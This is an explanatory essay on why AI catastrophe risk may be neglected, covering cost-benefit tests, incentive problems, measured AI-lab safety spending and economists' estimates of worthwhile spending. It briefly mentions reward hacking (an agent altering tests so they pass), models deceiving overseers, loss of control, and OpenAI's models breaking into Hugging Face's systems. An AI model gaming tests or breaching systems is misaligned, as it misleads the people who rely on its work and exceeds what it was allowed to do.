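# Why AI risks are neglected: small probabilities, future generations, short-term incentives and competing causes

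## What does it mean to say that AI risk is neglected?

Many economists and philosophers hold that societies put too little money and attention into preventing catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI). For example, an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, too competently for anyone to correct it in time, or a government or company might use AI to gain power no one else can check. Preventive work includes alignment research (getting systems to pursue what people actually want), interpretability (finding out why a system produces the outputs it does), testing before release, and regulation. People who call this work neglected usually blame the way people judge small probabilities, the incentives of companies and governments, or competition from other causes. Testing these explanations requires a clear definition of "neglected".

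### Small, or too small?

Calling AI risk "neglected" can mean that spending on AI safety is small, that it is small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, or that it is less than a stated benchmark justifies, such as a calculation of what the reduction in risk would be worth. Only the third is neglect in the strict sense. Anyone can check the first two by adding up budgets, but both can be true even when the spending is exactly right. A smoke alarm costs very little, especially compared with a house, but a household that buys one has not neglected fire.

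Spending on asteroid mapping illustrates the difference between spending little on a risk and spending too little. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, wrote in *Panic & predictability* (2006), an article for The Jerusalem Post, that the US space agency NASA spent $4 million a year on mapping large asteroids that pass close to the Earth. That was a small sum, and less than 0.04 per cent of NASA's budget of more than $10 billion, but neither figure is enough to determine whether it was too little.

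Posner had a test for whether spending on a risk is too low, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. The legal scholar Edward Parson examined it in *The Big One* (2007), a review of Posner's book on catastrophes. The test divides yearly spending on a risk by the loss if the disaster happened. The result is the yearly probability that the spending implies, and if the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, the spending is too low. Posner considered an asteroid two kilometres across that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion, so NASA's yearly spending of $4 million implied a probability of roughly 1 in 750 million a year. The scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher.

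Parson objected that the test compares totals, while a sensible decision depends on what the next dollar would achieve. If no available measure lowers the probability, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a cheap measure removes the whole risk, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. He put this in a formula. Let E be spending, L the loss, and P = kE^(−a) the probability, where a 1 per cent rise in spending lowers the probability by about a per cent. The spending that minimises the total cost, E + P·L, satisfies

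E/L = a·P

so Posner's test, E/L = P, is exact only when a equals 1.

The objection does not justify the $4 million budget. The expected loss was $12 billion a year, so a second $4 million would have paid for itself if it had reduced the risk by one part in 3,000. The objection is stronger for AI, because there is no equivalent of the catalogue of past impacts, and the effect of extra spending is about as uncertain as the probability of disaster. Anyone who says that AI risk is neglected needs estimates of the probability, the loss and the effect of spending, and a critic can dispute any of them.

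### The terms, and an example in numbers

A tail risk is an outcome with a low probability and a very large loss, such as a house fire for a family. The economist and Australian assistant minister Andrew Leigh puts the yearly chance of one at about 1 in 300 in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If every fire destroyed a $300,000 house, the family's expected loss would be $1,000 a year, and it would have reason to pay at least that much for perfect protection. Catastrophes are harder to handle than house fires because, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser explain in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, they are rare and their losses tend to be "fat-tailed", meaning that the next one may be far worse than any on record.

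An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a driver who speeds through a village saves himself two minutes but endangers pedestrians. A public good is something everyone benefits from, whether or not they paid for it. Street lighting, for instance, benefits every resident, so each has a reason to let the neighbours pay.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Humanity could not recover from one, just as a gambler who has lost his entire stake cannot keep playing to win it back. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord described two cases that fall short of extinction: a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves the survivors as foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that humanity can never escape.

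Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening this year and would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 trillion divided by 1,000, or $10 billion, so a programme that removed the risk for $2 billion would be a bargain. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, the disaster would not happen even without the programme, and an official who refused to fund it would appear to have been right to save the $2 billion.

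Waiting thirty years would do little to settle who was right. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 every year, the probability of thirty years without one is 97 per cent, and if the chance is zero, it is 100 per cent. Over a century, though, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed the same rate, 0.1 per cent a year, for human extinction, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

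### From asteroids to AI

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) was an early attempt to argue for neglect by comparing the attention a risk gets with the attention its severity warrants. It argues that asteroid strikes, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism all get too little. Posner left out superintelligent machines because, according to Parson, he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Parson agreed that all four risks merited more effort, but thought that the case for each rested on arguments specific to it and that Posner's general method added little.

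Bostrom counted AI among the neglected risks. He searched the Scopus database in August 2012 and found strikingly few academic papers on existential risk compared with topics he judged less important. He also warned that any new research money might go too heavily to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, and too little to more important ones, including machine superintelligence. He set a very high standard for how much attention the topic deserves because he counted the people who might live later, at least 10^16 of them even if humanity never leaves the Earth. A reader who gives possible people no weight will not accept that standard, and will need another before calling the topic neglected.

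Ord had worked on global poverty before concluding in *The Precipice* (2020) that the risks to humanity's future were just as urgent and "even more neglected". By then the claim was closely tied to longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Beard and Torres (2024) place longtermism second of three stages in the study of existential risk, after a techno-utopian stage and before one that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Leigh, in his lecture, makes the case less dependent on longtermism by citing work by the economist Charles Jones in which heavy spending on AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing.

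### What makes a reason structural

A shortfall in spending can have a fairly innocent cause. Bostrom suggested that the key concepts were new, and that before the atomic bomb there were hardly any existential risks that people could influence. If that were the only cause, spending would catch up as understanding spread. People may also misjudge the odds. Posner thought that people everywhere have trouble with low probabilities and tend to dismiss them.

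A structural reason is a feature of incentives or institutions that produces neglect even when the people involved are informed and well-meaning. In Posner's account of tsunami warnings, for example, the government of a poor country may know that a warning system is worth its cost and still wait, hoping that richer countries will pay. The richer countries may hold back because paying would reward the waiting. More information would not get the system built, because neither side is mistaken about the facts.

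Several kinds of evidence would support the explanation that incentives cause people to neglect a risk. People who understand the risk would spend too little on it in one job but act differently in another. Their behaviour would change when their incentives changed, for instance under a new liability rule, even if their beliefs stayed the same. Other risks with the same incentives would be neglected to a similar degree. The explanation would be weaker if better information alone ended the neglect, or if organisations without the incentive neglected the risk just as badly. For example, if a laboratory with no shareholders spent no more of its budget on safety than a listed company, pressure from shareholders would be a poor explanation for low safety spending.

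Pandemic preparedness offers a partial test of whether risks are neglected because of ignorance or incentives. Leigh points out that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all served as warnings, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. Ignorance is a poor explanation for this. But the episode does not show which incentive was at fault, and officials may have heard the warnings but misjudged the odds.

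### Leigh's wedge and the five forces behind it

Leigh writes M for mitigation, meaning any effort that lowers the risk of extinction. The marginal social benefit, MSB, is what one more unit of effort is worth to everyone. The marginal private benefit, MPB, is what it is worth to whoever pays for it. His central claim is that

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

Whoever pays to reduce a risk will stop too early, when spending more would cost them more than they gain but would still benefit the world by more than it costs. In the made-up disaster, a country that would bear 5 per cent of the $10 trillion loss has an expected gain of $500 million from the $2 billion programme, so it will not fund it alone. Twenty such countries would together have an expected gain of $10 billion, five times the programme's cost.

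The model also describes what the effort does. The probability of extinction, p, rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. Mitigation can work on either:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Both products are negative because effort restrains A and builds up D. For AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models and faster AI-assisted research. D includes alignment research, interpretability, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear. Leigh then names five forces that keep mitigation low.

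Future people bear the consequences of extinction risk, but they cannot vote, buy insurance, sue, or pay the living to be careful. Bostrom had already argued that people who may come to exist would pay astronomical sums for a little more caution now, but have no market in which to do so. Leigh acknowledges that this force depends on an ethical premise. If only harm to people who exist counts, the unborn lose nothing by never being born, and this part of the wedge disappears.

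Survival is a global public good, so countries can free-ride on one another. Safeguards that one government pays for protect everyone, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay. Countries would still have this reason to free-ride even if no one gave the future any weight.

Markets reward capability more than defence. A company that builds a stronger model earns profits or a strategic lead, while much of the benefit of its safety work goes to rivals and the public. Leigh compares this to a society that is better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe. But technical progress can also help defence. Leigh cites a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which progress raises risk directly but also supplies more resources and tools for protection. Whether progress increases risk overall depends on which technologies people build and in what order.

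Nobody knows the size of the risk. Insurers can price house fires from a long record, but no such record exists for extinction. Leigh infers that policymakers' estimates may be too low. This is the least secure of the five, since a thin record can also produce overestimates. Bostrom gives a reason to expect underestimates, because when an analysis assigns a catastrophe a minute probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may well be larger than that probability. The argument works well for asteroids or particle accelerators but has less force for AI, where published estimates run from zero to well above 10 per cent. Leigh's better argument is that we cannot learn from a terminal mistake and try again, which favours caution whether the estimates are too high or too low.

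Politicians also have little incentive to prevent disasters. Citizens benefit from prevention, but the officials who spend money and political effort on it get almost no credit, because the public sees a government respond to a crisis but doesn't see the disaster it prevented. Voters have little reason to correct this, because one person has too little influence over a global risk to make studying it worthwhile.

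### Shareholders and competing causes

Two other explanations fall outside Leigh's five forces: shareholder pressure, which Leigh does not discuss in his lecture, and externalities. A company whose owners reward this year's profit may skip a safety measure even if the company itself would bear the loss later. With an externality, the loss falls on outsiders, so even a company with endlessly patient owners would have reason to ignore it. Longer-term owners could therefore correct impatience without removing the externality.

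The other explanation is competition from other causes. Leigh mentions tight budgets and pressing demands, and Posner argued that busy officials ignore any risk below a high threshold of attention. Climate change is the competing cause that writers on AI most naturally cite. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts four decades of climate institutions and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending with a response to AI that he considers barely serious. His comparison supports the claim that AI gets less than climate change does, but it cannot show that climate change took anything away from AI. The climate effort is also an odd benchmark for how much AI should get, since he thinks even that effort is insufficient. Evidence of competition would be money or official time for AI safety shrinking, or growing more slowly, in the places where another cause was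 gaining.

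## How much is spent on AI safety?

There is no agreed total for what the world spends on AI safety. The available figures cover only how one company uses its chips, how much staff time another devotes to safety, and how many research papers deal with it. They are based on different definitions of safety and are shares of different totals, so they range from about 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent.

### What companies have disclosed

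The most informative company figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gave figures on the company's use of compute, the processing power of its chips. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For R&D driven by AI systems themselves, safety's share was about 12 per cent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

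The 12 per cent figure covers only R&D carried out by AI agents, so it cannot be added to the 6 per cent figure or treated as the top of a range. The two figures may differ because the largest training runs make up a much larger share of the overall total than of the agents' work, but this is a guess.

A single week's figure may also not be typical, because safety's share depends on how much compute other projects use. Suppose safety projects use 6 units of compute out of 100, and the company then starts a training run that needs another 50. Safety's share falls to 4 per cent, even though safety projects still use 6 units. Anthropic also decided for itself which projects counted as safety work. It plans to have independent evaluators monitor figures like these, which would let outsiders check how it classified the projects.

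Percentages of compute do not show how much money a company spends. The Indian Express reported in September that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

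Anthropic filed a public version of its IPO filing on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sorts the company's main costs into serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety is not a separate category, and most safety spending would presumably fall under R&D. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers.

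These figures still allow a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.93 billion of the compute bill went on training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about $356 million for six months, or about 4 per cent of Anthropic's total compute spending over that period. That is roughly $710 million a year.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The sample week fell just after the six months that the accounts cover. The $5.93 billion is a minimum, but it includes internal use of Claude that may be unrelated to R&D. Salaries are not included. The result is best read as hundreds of millions of dollars a year at one company.

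Safety spending can also grow quickly while its share stays constant. Tom's Hardware estimates that the same category of compute cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. If safety had taken 6 per cent in both years, the amount would have risen from $72 million to $356 million. That would be a large improvement judged by the number of experiments, but not if safety has to keep pace with capability.

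OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other areas. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

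The growth rate alone does not show safety's share of the work. For example, a laboratory's researchers might spend 100 of their 2,000 working weeks on safety in January and 177 in September, an increase of 77 per cent. Safety's share would rise from 5 to 8.5 per cent if all other work stayed level, but would stay at 5 per cent if other work also grew by 77 per cent.

OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, that is a percentage of the computing that OpenAI monitors, and the overhead varies a good deal with the type of work. Detectors that use little compute scan a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more capable AI agents.

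This counts as safety spending because it may prevent harm today, but it does not fund research into how to build a safer model. A total that includes it will be much larger than one that covers only research.

A figure for the whole industry would need the same measurement, defined the same way, from Google DeepMind, Meta and the other large developers. It would also have to include money from the government institutes, public research grants and charitable donors that pay for safety work outside the companies. That money would raise the world total but would not change the share of a company's own resources that goes to safety.

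### Staff and research papers

In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). A large airliner carries about 300 passengers. By the end of September, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, according to the newsletter thezvi, so 300 safety workers across the AI companies would equal less than 6 per cent of Anthropic's workforce.

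That comparison is rough, because the 5,300 include salespeople and lawyers, and OpenAI's safety effort grew considerably after Olson wrote. Headcounts also depend on job titles, so they can leave out an engineer on a product team who builds tests for dangerous behaviour and include someone on a safety team who spends most of the week on customers' complaints.

Research papers are easier to count because conferences publish them. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. The AI safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and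 catastrophe.

On that definition, safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The total number of accepted papers almost tripled over the same years, so the number of safety papers grew even faster than their share, from about 35 to about 1,290. Academic researchers no longer ignore AI safety. Bostrom's 2012 search found few papers, though it was on the narrower subject of existential risk.

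A looser definition gives a higher share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on "safety and reliability" among publications from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. These papers made up 438 of 3,140 from academia (14 per cent) and 255 of 1,272 from companies (20 per cent). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and published much less on policy or on risks that appear after release.

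Part of the gap between 6.4 and 20 per cent comes from including reliability. Silva also divides by all accepted papers at the ten conferences, including many that have little to do with the models people worry about, while the higher figure is a share of work on generative AI alone. The two counts also cover different periods.

Neither count measures effort, since a paper may be one student's summer project or the work of a large team with thousands of chips. Companies can also keep capability research secret for commercial reasons while publishing their safety work, which would make safety's share of papers larger than its share of research. But a count of conference papers could also understate safety research. Silva describes AI safety as a community that grew up mainly outside universities, so some of its work may never reach a conference.

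### What counts as safety work

Much of the disagreement over these figures concerns work that makes a product more reliable. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to repair a program so that it passes all its tests, and the agent alters the tests instead. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. A company that trains its models not to do this gets a product that customers will pay more for. The training may also reduce the chance that a later, more capable model will deceive the people overseeing it. An accountant could reasonably record the cost under either product development or safety.

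Companies have a motive to count such work as safety, because a higher figure makes them look more responsible. Critics who want to show neglect have a motive to leave it out. One test is whether the company would have paid for the work even if it cared only about sales. If so, the work may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that the company is giving up anything to protect the public.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. An agent that stops cheating on its tests will complete more real tasks, which helps its developer build the next model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers how this overlap affects attempts to regulate the split between safety and capability research. Gan writes that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training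 a model or running one. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, because both may involve training a model on the same chips, and the difference lies in what the researchers hope to learn.

Silva also objects to the usual definition, arguing that it leaves out harms that AI already causes, above all to Black people, such as those from a health algorithm that referred Black patients for care too rarely. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in the sample mention race. Including discrimination would raise the total for safety, but it would also change what the total measures, since work on either biased hiring software or loss of control over AI does little about the other. The narrower definition is the relevant one for judging whether societies neglect AI catastrophes.

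Even with an agreed definition of safety research, its share of a laboratory's resources depends on whether compute, staff or money is measured. Safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, as Anthropic has pointed out. A hypothetical laboratory might have 200 researchers, 40 of them in safety, with each capability researcher using four times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety would then have 20 per cent of the researchers but only about 6 per cent of the compute. If everyone earned the same, and compute took two-thirds of the budget and salaries the rest, safety would get about 11 per cent of the money.

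A low share of compute does not prove that a company is giving its safety teams too little. More chips would help a team that has experiments waiting in a queue, but would do little for one that lacks people or ideas. How often a company turns down its safety researchers' requests would be better evidence.

### The ratios side by side

| What counts as safety | What it is compared with | Share | Source and period |
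|---|---|---|---|
| Safety projects at Anthropic | Compute for AI R&D | About 6% | Mint, 13–20 July 2026 |
| Safety projects at Anthropic | Compute for AI-driven R&D | About 12% | Mint, 13–20 July 2026 |
| Safety projects at Anthropic, in dollars | All compute spending | About 4% | Rough estimate from Tom's Hardware, first half of 2026 |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's models | The computing being monitored | About 20% extra | Xataka, August 2026 |
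| Papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | All papers at ten conferences | 6.4% | Silva, 2025 |
| Papers on safety and reliability | Companies' papers on generative AI | 20% | *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2020 to March 2025 |

People often compare safety spending with spending on data centres. The largest technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Anthropic's safety compute, at roughly $710 million a year, is about 0.1 per cent of that. If a looser definition of safety tripled Anthropic's figure, it would still be only 0.3 per cent.

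The comparison gives a sense of scale but is a poor measure of priorities, because it sets one company's safety spending against the building programmes of several others. Capital spending also buys equipment that lasts for years and mostly serves many purposes, including safety research, which runs on the same kind of chips. It would be equally careless to apply Anthropic's 6 per cent to the entire $725 billion and conclude that the industry spends $43.5 billion on safety. The two calculations use the same percentage, but their results differ by a factor of about sixty.

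Ratios also change as people repeat them. Mint, Infobae and The Indian Express all took Anthropic's 12 per cent to be safety's share of the compute for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reported that AI-driven R&D made up 12 per cent of all R&D compute, which is probably a mistake. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merged the figures into "6 to 12%" of computing resources and described the work as safety monitoring, though Anthropic reported on its monitoring separately.

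OpenAI's 20 per cent figure was also misreported. Xataka's headline refers to AI companies that already devote 20 per cent of their resources to alignment, although the article itself explains that OpenAI is not devoting a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to the problem.

Assumptions can come to be quoted as facts in the same way. Gan's model assumes a laboratory that puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. No one measured these figures at a real company, but "5 per cent goes to safety" would be easy to quote without saying so. A reader could still check that figure against Gan's model, but a ratio of safety to capability spending that circulates without a date, a named source or an account of what it covers can't be checked, and it should carry no weight in an argument about neglect.

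### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would acquire later. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and sets aside 20 for safety. If its total doubles every year, it will have 1,600 units after four years, and the same 20 will be 1.25 per cent of them. The company could keep its promise while safety's share fell well below the 6 per cent that Anthropic reported in 2026.

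By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep even this version of its promise. It disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the planned four, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 per cent.

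Those people were unnamed, and Leike had just left after disagreeing with the company's leadership over its priorities. But his complaint is unusually direct evidence, because he ran the research, knew what he had asked for, and was describing experiments that his team had struggled to run. OpenAI had set the target itself, so there was no need for an outside estimate of how much safety research was worth. The pledge had no published schedule or independent check, so outsiders could not see whether the company was meeting it until people left and talked.

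## How much would it be worth spending?

Whether hundreds of millions of dollars a year at one company is too little depends on how much reducing the risk is worth. Several economists and philosophers have tried to estimate this, mostly with the methods governments use to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air.

### A package for $400 billion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

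They use risk estimates from Ord, who put the chance of a catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

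Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an American dies if a catastrophe happens | 5 billion deaths among at most 9 billion people | At least 5/9 |
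| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

The $7 million is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The $7 million was the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and the 7 per cent discount rate was the highest that the US regulatory office told agencies to use. Both choices lower the estimated benefit, but the package still passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already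 alive. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The least certain number is the 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining 1,000 possible versions of the present world, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The package would still break even if the true figure were about 0.06 percentage points.

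AI safety and governance would also receive only up to $10 billion of the package's $319.6 billion, about 3 per cent, while nearly $300 billion would go to biological threats. Unlike the AI spending, the biological spending can also be justified by historical frequency, because Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad have come about once a century.

On the same assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would still pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 1 in 65,000. On Ord's figures, AI poses a risk of about 1 per cent per decade, so the money would need to remove only about one part in 700 of that risk. But $10 billion over ten years is $1 billion a year, not much more than the roughly $710 million a year that Anthropic's safety compute seems to cost. The calculation is a good argument for spending the first $10 billion,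 but it does not show what the next $10 billion would achieve, or that the world now spends less than $1 billion a year.

### Jones's share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income would be worth spending on AI risk alone. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans cut back on ordinary economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount for Covid. The analogy is also limited because people knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas no measure against AI risk has an effect that is so well understood.

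He then uses the value that US agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this comes to between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

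Jones's model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. If s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The formula is close to Parson's condition for the best amount to spend. Jones considers an η of 0.01, a δ of 1 per cent and a v of 180 to be cautious values, and with these the right side is 1.8 per cent.

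In the full model, people face a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these results.

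Jones's figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP is hard to reconcile with his own value of life. Spending that share for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. By his figures, it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000. The problem seems to be that Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with ten years of income, as if both were in the same units. If so, the shares of GDP in his results are too high.

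A direct calculation avoids this problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for one year costs $850 per person. On Jones's main assumptions, it would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350, less than half the cost. If the risk were 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same spending would be worth about $1,700, twice the cost. The case for spending 1 per cent of GDP on AI safety therefore depends heavily on the probability of disaster and on how much the spending reduces it, more so than Jones's headline results suggest.

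### Why Growiec and Prettner's figures are larger

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity once AI systems have taken over the main decisions in the economy. To avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever. To avoid a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent.

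For immediate extinction, their formula reduces to a short expression:

share given up = 1 − exp[−p(ln C + g/r)]

Here p is the chance of extinction, C is present consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is the growth rate after the takeover, and r is the discount rate. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, g/r is 10. Their results imply that ln C is about 10.8, so if p is 10 per cent, the share is 1 − exp(−2.08), or 87.5 per cent.

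This is larger than Jones's figure partly because the payment removes the risk completely, whereas in Jones's model even unlimited spending leaves half of it. The planner also cares about an endless future, while Jones counts only the remaining lives of people alive now. That future is also much richer than the present. At 30 per cent growth, an economy becomes eight times larger in seven or eight years, so people who gave up 87.5 per cent of their consumption would by then live as well as they do today. The figure is a share of that future wealth, so it should not be applied to this year's GDP.

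Growiec and Prettner say that their 10 per cent result holds even with the estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 per cent. But the two 1 per cent risks in that result apply only after an AI takeover, which is very unlikely in their own reconstruction of LeCun's view. If the overall chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent, the formula gives a share of about 0.2 per cent, which in the United States would still be around $40 billion a year.

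### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan measures safety spending in computing power. The model covers 18 months in which AI systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Without extra safety work, the model has a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI in that time. If a regulator moves some compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, the probability of this catastrophe falls to 51 per cent, and customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received. If the probability starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

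Gan presents these numbers as the consequences of a scenario, though a cut of 24 percentage points for two months of services would be a very good trade. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent, a figure based on the paper's interpretation of another of the group's judgements. Because Gan assumed that safety research works, the model cannot be evidence that it does. The model is more useful for comparing ways to pay for that research if it works.

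### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Most of these calculations start from somebody's estimate of a probability. The most widely cited estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and included questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the means were above 10 per cent because some researchers gave very high figures.

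AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general version of the question rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

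Only about a tenth of the researchers who received the survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. But researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less. The wording also strongly affected some answers. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation.

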